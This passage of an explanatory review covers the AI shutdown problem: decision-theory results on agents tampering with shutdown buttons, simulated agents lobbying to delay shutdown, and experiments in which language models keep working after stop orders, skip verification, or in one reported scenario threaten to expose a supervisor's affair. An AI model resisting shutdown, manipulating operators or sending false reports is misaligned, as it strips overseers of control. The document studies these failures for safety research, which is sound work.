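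Suppose the fact-finder would rather find nothing now and 101 facts at the next step than 50 facts now and nothing at the next step, which takes only modest patience. Suppose also that it is indifferent between being shut down at the next step and running through that step without finding anything. By transitivity, it would rather find nothing now and 101 facts at the next step than find 50 facts now and then be shut down. It will therefore give up 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would otherwise be certain.

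The same patience can make an agent sacrifice facts to be shut down. If the agent valued a shutdown at the next step as much as 101 facts, it would prefer 10 facts followed by a shutdown to 60 facts followed by 40 more. The theorem implies that a patient agent will make at least one of these two kinds of sacrifice.

These comparisons treat outcomes as certain, but tampering usually changes only their probability. If tampering lowers the chance of a shutdown from 0.4 to 0.1, an agent that adds up expected facts will give up at most 0.3 × 101 = 30.3 facts to do it. That is still more than half of the 50 facts it would otherwise have found.

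Designers could make the agent impatient. If it valued facts at the next step only a tenth as much as facts now, it would give up at most 3.03 facts to tamper. But it would also choose 11 facts now over 101 at the next step. Nayebi's guarantees for several rounds depended on the same tradeoff. Thornley thinks this approach is promising if people can ensure that tampering requires giving up more than the agent is willing to, but any impatience makes the agent less useful.

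Developers could also train the agent to dislike tampering, which drops the condition that it doesn't care about tampering as such. Thornley doubts that anyone could tell whether the dislike was general enough. An agent rewarded for not standing between a person and the button may learn to avoid tampering, or it may learn only to avoid standing there, and later build a decoy button or threaten the person. The dislike could also be too weak, like the finite penalty that a larger paperclip factory outweighed.

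### Why one ranking cannot produce the behaviour

In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, which grew out of discussions with Sami Petersen, John Wentworth gives a shorter explanation based on what the agent should be willing to give up resources for.

Let A1 and A2 be two outcomes in which the button isn't pressed, where A2 is better by the agent's normal goal, and let B be an outcome in which it is pressed. A useful agent spends resources to turn A1 into A2. If it also leaves the button to people, it refuses to spend resources to turn A1 or A2 into B, or B into either of them. If it refused because it considered the outcomes equally good, it would rank A1 equal to B and B equal to A2. It would then have to rank A1 equal to A2, and it would not spend resources to turn A1 into A2. So the refusals must reflect a preferential gap.

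An agent with an ordinary utility function has no such gaps, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. It might refuse a single trade because it would lose more utility than it gained. But suppose outcomes without a press have utilities of 10, 20 and 30, and the agent refuses to give up 1 unit of utility to switch between any of them and B, in either direction. No ordinary utility function fits these refusals, because B's utility would have to be within 1 of all three numbers. Wentworth adds that training with a single number as the reward presumably cannot produce a gap either.

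This argument assumes that we can recognise when an agent is giving something up to influence the button. A reader of the post imagines an AI built to make money for its owner, which persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to people who run money-making AIs. The stipend is income, but it also gives the owner a reason not to switch the AI off. Another reader proposes inspecting the AI's reasoning to see whether it counted the lower chance of a button press in the plan's favour. That would require far better tools for examining the internal workings of AI systems.

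### Which assumption each design drops

Most of the designs in earlier sections, and two more, avoid the theorems by giving up something they assume:

| Design | What it gives up |
| --- | --- |
| Utility indifference, with its offset term | Option Set Independence |
| A dislike of tampering, or a strict ranking with the button's treatment at the top | Indifference to tampering as such |
| Heavy discounting of the future | Patience |
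| Preferences only between lives of the same length | Completeness |
| Uncertainty about the goal | The assumption that tampering changes only the probability of a press |

The classification of utility indifference comes from Thornley. The table omits agents that seek their own shutdown because they give up none of the First Theorem's conditions. They behave as the theorem predicts, and their designers accept that they will try to get the shutdown button pressed.

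### No preference between lives of different length

Thornley's own proposal gives up Completeness. The agent has preferences between histories of the same length but a preferential gap between any two of different lengths. For example, it prefers a long life with 5 facts to a long life with 4, but has no preference between either of these and any short life.

He combines this with a rule called *Timestep Dominance*. The agent compares two options separately for each time it might be shut down. If one option is at least as good for every shutdown time and better for at least one, the agent prefers it.

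Suppose the agent can earn 1 now and 2 at the next step, and blocking the button costs it the 1. If it leaves the button alone, it has an 80% chance of being shut down after the first step. Blocking cuts this to 20%:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 3 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |

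An agent that maximises the expected total blocks the button, but Thornley's agent compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2, so it leaves the button alone.

This works because tampering leaves the agent worse off however long it runs. Thornley expects resistance to use up resources, and usually it will. The false progress report from the earlier example is an exception. It saves time, so the agent does better by sending it however long it runs, and an agent that follows Timestep Dominance would send it.

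Agents with preferential gaps face another objection. Suppose an agent has a long life with 10 paperclips, and somebody offers it a short life in exchange. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. It may then trade the short life for a long one with 9 paperclips, which it likes less than what it started with. Wentworth and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences lead agents into strategies like this. Petersen claims in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that they need not. In the comments on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley explains that an agent can avoid the loss by choosing a whole plan in advance and sticking to it. The agent then behaves, in that situation, as if its preferences were complete.

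Wentworth worries about where such plans may lead. Suppose the outcomes A1, A2 and B have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the button is pressed only in B. The agent could cause a press in cases with a total probability of 0.2 that would have ended in A1, then prevent a press in other cases with the same total probability so that they end in A2. The probabilities are now 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A press is as likely as before and A2 is more likely, but the agent now partly decides when the press comes. Participants in the discussion call this *trammelling*.

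Thornley replies that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but cannot reverse a preference the agent already has, and under Timestep Dominance the agent already prefers not to resist shutdown. This reply again holds only if tampering makes the agent worse off at every length. But if A1 is worth 10 and A2 is worth 20, the average without a press is 15 before the exchange and (0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 20) / 0.6 = 18.3 after it. The cases with a press are no worse, so an agent that applies Timestep Dominance to these averages prefers the exchange unless making it loses too much utility. Utility indifference had the same fault when an arm pressed the button after tails. Designers would probably need a causal comparison of the kind Olah and Taylor used, in which the agent cannot improve an average by choosing which cases count towards it.

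Thorstad objects to how much agents trained on Thornley's principle would give up. Suppose a task lasts two steps, but the agent can add three more and collect coins it couldn't otherwise reach. Developers using the principle want the agent to be equally likely to choose either length, so it would skip the longer life half the time, however many coins were available. Thorstad compares this with a bad argument for tax evasion, on which a taxpayer would be richer for not having paid, whether or not they go to jail. That argument ignores how paying affects the chance of jail.

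Whether this loss matters depends on who should decide how long the agent runs. If the operators should decide, they want an agent that ignores its own influence on the decision. If they expect the agent to keep itself running, for example by recharging its battery, the same neutrality makes it perform poorly.

### An agent that is unsure of its goal

*The Off-Switch Game* still has the agent maximize expected utility, but changes what it knows. The robot has the same utility function as the human, but is uncertain what that function is. It can carry out a plan without consulting her, propose the plan and wait for her to decide whether to switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which has a utility of 0.

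Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth 10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. If she is rational, she stops the plan exactly when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving her the switch. The game's main theorem is that with a rational human this gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

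The gain comes from the connection between her decision and the plan's value. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never be better than the best alternative. That connection is also why Thornley's First Theorem, which assumes that tampering changes only the probability of a press, does not apply to the design. Here, when nobody stops the robot, the plan is certain to be good if the robot waited, but still has a 20% chance of being bad if it disabled the switch.

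The robot has to allow for human error. If the human makes the right decision with probability q, waiting is worth 8q − 4(1 − q) = 12q − 4, so the robot leaves her the switch only if she is right at least two-thirds of the time. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan gets 9.7 by acting at once, so it leaves her the switch only if she is right at least about 98% of the time. If it is certain that the plan is good, any chance of a mistaken shutdown makes it bypass her. The paper says this is proper in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

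For a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives the gain from waiting:

Gain = σ² × (average responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

The human's responsiveness is how much more likely she becomes to let the plan go ahead as its value to her rises. The other term is the expected loss if she pressed the switch at random. Greater uncertainty strengthens the robot's reason to wait, but designers cannot simply add more of it, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants generates less value. That loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose between. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this trade-off between deference and efficiency as a fine balance.

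The robot also defers only while the human is its sole source of information. Suppose she is right 90% of the time, so waiting is worth 6.8. If the robot could disable the switch, learn her preferences with certainty from another source, and then decide, it would expect 8 and would do that instead. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out this limit and adds that behaviour alone does not reveal both what a person wants and how rational she is. Someone who lets a machine continue may approve of its plan or may have missed a flaw in it, so the designers have to build in assumptions about which is more likely.

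Those assumptions bring back the original difficulty, because programmers can misspecify the beliefs from which an agent learns its goal as easily as the goal itself. Suppose the plan has an 80% chance of being good, but an error in the code makes the robot start out believing the chance is 99%. If the human is right 90% of the time, the robot values waiting for her at 8.89 and acting at once at 9.7, so it acts at once, whereas it would have waited if it had started with the correct belief.

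Carey checks this failure against the five requirements and finds that an agent that learns its values can fail each of them when the reward function is wrong and designers apply the usual patches, such as a reward for shutting down. More evidence may not help, because an agent that starts from a faulty prior or reward function may never reach the right answer. The favourable theorems hold if the programmers made no such errors, but that is when the button is least needed.

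### When somebody asks the agent to stop

Uncertainty about the goal is also part of Thorstad's reply to Thornley. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something unpleasant on the pavement than leave it there, but drops it when told to. The dog has one preference in general and another *conditional* on a command. Thorstad argues that the First Theorem describes only general preferences, because Thornley's agent has not been asked to stop when it decides what to do about the button.

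He therefore adds an earlier step in which people may request a shutdown. A request can change the agent's decision in two ways. It is evidence that continuing may be disastrous, so the agent may come to expect a better outcome from shutting down. It also becomes part of the agent's history, and an agent that respects what people want may mind having blocked the button after being told to stop, even if it doesn't mind in general whether it touched the button.

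Suppose U_N is fixed and the agent uses the switch combination with a shutdown payoff of 8. Before, it left the button alone because that was worth 9.2 and blocking was worth 8.9. Now the programmers announce that they want to shut it down, and the agent thinks the probability of a press if it does nothing is 0.9, up from 0.4. If blocking would still reduce that probability to 0.1, leaving the button alone is now worth 1 + 7.2 = 8.2, and blocking is still worth 8.9. The request therefore leads the agent to block the button. As Soares and colleagues argued, learning what the programmers want does not help if the agent still judges by its current goal.

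Thorstad's argument succeeds against a fixed U_N in two kinds of case. In the first, the request reveals a fact that matters to U_N. If the programmers warn a paperclip agent that its machines are about to catch fire, and this lowers its best normal outcome from 10 to 2, leaving the button alone is worth 0.2 + 7.2 = 7.4 and blocking it is worth 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. In the second, defiance already lowers U_N enough, as with the paperclip agent that lost 40 by defying its operators.

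Even then, the agent may act before the request comes. If it does worse whenever people ask it to stop, it has a reason to keep them from asking, perhaps by falsely reassuring them. The request now plays the role of the button, and Thornley's reasoning applies one step earlier. Thorstad's own version of the problem requires that agents not prevent shutdown requests, so a preference that takes effect only after a request cannot fully solve it. The agent would also need a preference against manipulating people before they make a request.

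Thorstad mainly asks a narrower question than the design problem: whether the theorems support the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that would stop when asked before it caused an existential catastrophe. He argues that supporting this claim also requires showing that the agent would be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, even after an emphatic warning. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that *always* do what people want, but an agent can fall short of that and still care enough to stop. Like Thorstad's point about agents with many goals, this counts against a forecast but gives designers no way to make sure that a particular agent cares enough.

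Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), whose work Thorstad also discusses, give a reason to expect that many trained agents will avoid shutdown. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the right behaviour in the situations the agent met. The agent then enters an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or carry on. For any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice there, we can create another by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a new state that the agent can keep returning to. Under this second function, shutting down is no longer best if the agent discounts the future only slightly. The swap affects only states outside training, so training is equally likely to produce either function. Each additional state that the agent can keep returning to gives another function under which shutting down is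 not best.

Thorstad rejects the starting assumption, because trained systems carry what they learn into new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across an albino snake. Similarly, an agent might learn to honour shutdown requests in general. He accepts that ordinary training may contain too few shutdown requests for an agent to learn this, and sees merit in adding more.

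## What simulated agents and language models do

Theorems about utility functions cannot establish what trained systems will do, but experiments provide some evidence. In some simulations, the experimenters write the agent's reward function, so they can compare the agent's behaviour with the formulas. With language models, experimenters use ordinary language to assign a task and order the model to stop, and nobody knows what, if anything, the model maximises.

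### A car factory that can lobby

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman simulates an agent that runs a car factory. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. When people decide they want no more petrol cars, they press a button. A petrol car is worth 2 to the agent before the press and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. The press changes the agent's goal instead of shutting the agent down, but the agent has the same kind of reason to care about the button as under the switch combination.

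People press the button at the end of step 6 unless the agent interferes. The agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varies the agent's lobbying power, the number of steps by which one such action moves the press.

Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the button press at every lobbying power above zero that Holtman tried. At a power of 0.6, each lobbying action delays the press by 0.6 of a step, but the agent makes one fewer petrol car, which is worth 2. The agent earns about 20 from petrol cars in each full step of delay, instead of 10 from electric cars, so each lobbying action gains roughly 6 before discounting and before subtracting the lost car. At a power of 1.5 or more, people never pressed the button during the factory's 25 steps.

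Holtman also tried balancing the two goals in advance by changing what an electric car is worth after the press. Of the seven values he tested, only a value of 2 stopped the lobbying. The agent lobbied for a later press at values of 1.5 or less and for an earlier one at 2.5 or more.

He then added a version of the offset term, which the agent calculates at the moment of the press. The corrected agent did not lobby at any of the five powers tested, from 0.2 to 5. It built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after the press. The agent in these simulations searches every plan with perfect knowledge of its world. Its behaviour therefore confirms which plan scores highest under the reward function, but is not evidence of what a trained agent would learn.

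### Where the correction fails in the factory

The correction does not help if tampering serves the normal goal. In one set of runs, the agent can press or disable the button in step 3, and either action changes production in that step by the same percentage. If tampering lowers production by 1%, the agent leaves the button alone. If tampering doesn't change production, all three options are equally good. If it raises production by 1% (a tenth of a car), the agent tampers, and pressing and disabling are equally good. The false progress report described earlier was attractive for the same reason.

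Holtman proposes making the shutdown button harder to tamper with. A control centre could keep sending signed messages that allow the agent to continue with its normal goal, and the agent would treat their absence as a press of the button. To disable the button, the agent would have to forge the messages by breaking the encryption or stealing the key.

The corrected agent also plans as if no press will come, although it knows exactly when one will. It stops production during step 6 to double the capacity of its petrol line, which it then never uses. In another run, the agent will lose its ability to build electric cars at step 10 unless it gives up one car in step 3. The uncorrected agent gives up the car, but the corrected agent does not and builds nothing from step 10 on.

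Holtman fixes this by adding to the normal goal a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever the agent could no longer achieve a minimum under its second goal. The penalty also affects which sub-agents the agent builds. It makes the agent choose a stoppable controller for a second petrol line over an unstoppable one that takes the same effort, whereas the corrected agent is indifferent between them without the penalty. Applying only 90% of the offset also makes the agent choose the stoppable controller, but it then starts lobbying again.

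However, the second goal counts only finished cars, so none of these agents has a reason to ensure that a sub-agent building only petrol engines can be stopped. Holtman claims that his design meets all five requirements of Soares and colleagues. For successors, this claim depends on his assumption that advanced agents will want to keep control of what they build because they can't be sure which sub-goals they will pursue later.

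Holtman's simulation also allows the agent's reward function to change, which was impossible in the three-step model. An outsider offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies to postpone the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. The penalty raises the threshold by 5,000 cars because each car is worth 2. Holtman warns that a very large penalty would make the agent devote a lot of resources to protection against remote dangers such as meteorites, and give in to threats that are not very credible.

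### Agents trained to be neutral about how long they run

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn from rewards as they move around a small grid collecting coins. In their main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Agents trained on an ordinary reward, which was based on the value of the coins and included nothing for staying on, learned to press the delaying button almost every time.

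The alternative reward encourages the agent to have no preference between runs of different lengths, as Thornley proposed. It divides the coins the agent collects by the most it could have collected in a run of that length. It lowers this score the more often the agent has chosen that length in the current series of runs. If the agent has made one more long run than short runs, a perfect long run earns 10% less than a perfect short one. The agent can't observe its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and collect as much as it can in the time available.

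Agents trained this way pressed the button about half the time. They therefore collected coins worth about 2.5 per run on average, compared with 3 for the ordinary agents. This is a small example of the loss Thorstad objects to.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used the reward to train agents controlled by neural networks, then tested them in situations that were not part of their training. They measured Usefulness, the share of the available coins that an agent collects in runs of the length it has chosen, so an agent can score higher while collecting fewer coins overall. The neutral agents scored higher on Usefulness than agents trained on an ordinary reward, by 11% with one standard training algorithm (PPO) and 18% with another (A2C).

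*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports using the reward to fine-tune two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a setting unlike their training, Cullen and colleagues let the models pay to influence when a shutdown would happen. Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 before the training to 0.30 after it, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Influencing the shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half the prompts before the training, but afterwards on only 1% of prompts for Qwen and almost none for Llama.

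A probability of 0.30 is still far from Thornley's ideal, because an agent that followed Timestep Dominance would never choose an option that left it worse off at every run length. The grid experiments also don't test obedience, because shutdown in them is just the end of a run and the agent has no second goal that rewards it for stopping on command.

### Language models told that a shutdown is coming

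A language model given a task and a stop order is not known to maximise any combined utility function. Nobody has written a normal utility function (U_N) or a shutdown utility function (U_S) for it, and it may not trade finished work against shutdown at a stable rate. One way to look for such a rate is to ask questions like those in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025). The model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a shutdown whose length is rated from 0 to 10. If a model consistently weighed points against shutdown and preferred shorter shutdowns, it would switch away from 3 at most once as the length increased.

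Most shutdown experiments use a simpler measure, how often a model carries on with its task. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested thirteen models in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). As Thorstad reports, they gave each model a series of maths problems and told it partway through that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

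Telling the models in the user's message to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction explicitly applied even if shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. This last instruction describes a strict ranking in words, but it does not guarantee that the model will follow that ranking.

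Benavoli and colleagues report that the study also found most models more likely to resist when the instruction permitting shutdown appeared in the system prompt instead of the user's message. The system prompt contains standing instructions that normally take precedence over the user's, so an agent that simply ranked instructions by authority should have resisted less.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 reply by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, attributes the behaviour to unclear instructions. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each condition:

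| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Their measure was stricter than the one Schlatter and colleagues used. It counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, even if the model only tried to submit its answers early. Gemini therefore did not necessarily sabotage its shutdown in the 93% of runs counted as non-compliant. Under the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

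When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its stated reason was that it needed to finish the maths task or save its progress. In 89% of these cases, its reasoning also included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Google DeepMind concludes that the test provides little evidence of a drive to survive, though it does not rule out a mild preference for staying on. Its researchers don't claim that their wording would work in every environment, and the original experimenters' clarified prompts worked less well.

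This reply rebuts the idea that the models value survival for its own sake. But the paperclip agent didn't value it that way either, and disconnected its switch only to make more paperclips. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems, then accepts shutdown once they are done, is consistent with that argument. One commenter on the post raises a similar objection and suggests that the models recognise that avoiding shutdown would help but give more weight to an explicit instruction. Another replies that the results require only reasoning about the task at hand, not a general tendency towards self-preservation learned in training.

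### Stop requests in the middle of real work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models on a wider range of work. They inserted a stop request into records of agents doing programming tasks and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a signature showing whether the request came from its trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance.

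The tasks came from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations with software developers. The researchers took 50 tasks or conversations from each and tested six kinds of stop request at ten positions, running 63,000 tests in total. Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

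They also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check, using 300 requests per model on each benchmark. In a separate test, they hid stop requests in files and query results that the models read during their work. Nobody had authorised these requests, so the models should have ignored them. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one | Stops after a hidden request |
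| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When a model can't check a signature on shutdown requests, a high rate of non-compliance may partly reflect sensible caution. Fable 5 ignored many genuine requests but also nearly all the hidden ones, while Gemini obeyed most requests of both kinds. If a shutdown test doesn't let a model verify an order, it is hard to tell reluctance to stop from doubt about who is asking.

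On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt does not explain every case. In 25.8%, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. On SWE-bench, Kimi verified one scheduled shutdown but postponed it because it had not yet submitted its finished work. Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons, and caution that a stated reason may not be the real motive.

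These failures differ from the one in Theorem 1 of Soares and colleagues. An agent with the switch combination may try to prevent the button from being pressed, but it stops once the button is pressed. A model that verifies a shutdown order and keeps working fails the first requirement, which the switch combination meets.

The models also did not become steadily less likely to comply with requests to stop as they progressed. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's non-compliance rose from 1.6% for requests near the start of the record to 6.1% near the end. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it described the request as suspicious less often.

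The models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Two other language models judged how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. After the stop request, the real conversations in SWE-chat were harder to identify as tests, with an average score of 0.788, compared with 0.948 for SWE-bench and 0.975 for Terminal-Bench.

ShutdownMod does not test whether a model would try to prevent the shutdown request from being made. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would count as fully compliant. Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment that gave Claude 4 such an opportunity. The model read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is a blocking action in the three-step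 model, but the experiment does not show that Claude was maximising a fixed U_N.

### Seeking a press

Holtman's factory does test the opposite incentive, because the uncorrected agent lobbied for an earlier press when electric cars were worth enough after it.

Of the language-model experiments described here, the one by Cullen and colleagues comes closest to testing whether models try to cause a shutdown, because the models could pay to influence its timing. It is unclear from their abstract whether the models paid to delay shutdown or to bring it forward. Schlatter and colleagues, Biyani and colleagues, and Google DeepMind measured whether models avoided or obeyed a shutdown, not whether they tried to cause one. The hidden requests in ShutdownMod don't test this either, since a model that obeys one may have mistaken it for a real order.

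In a direct test, shutting down when ordered to would have to be worth more to the model than finishing its task. The model would also need a way to influence whether the order came, for example through what it told its operator about its work.
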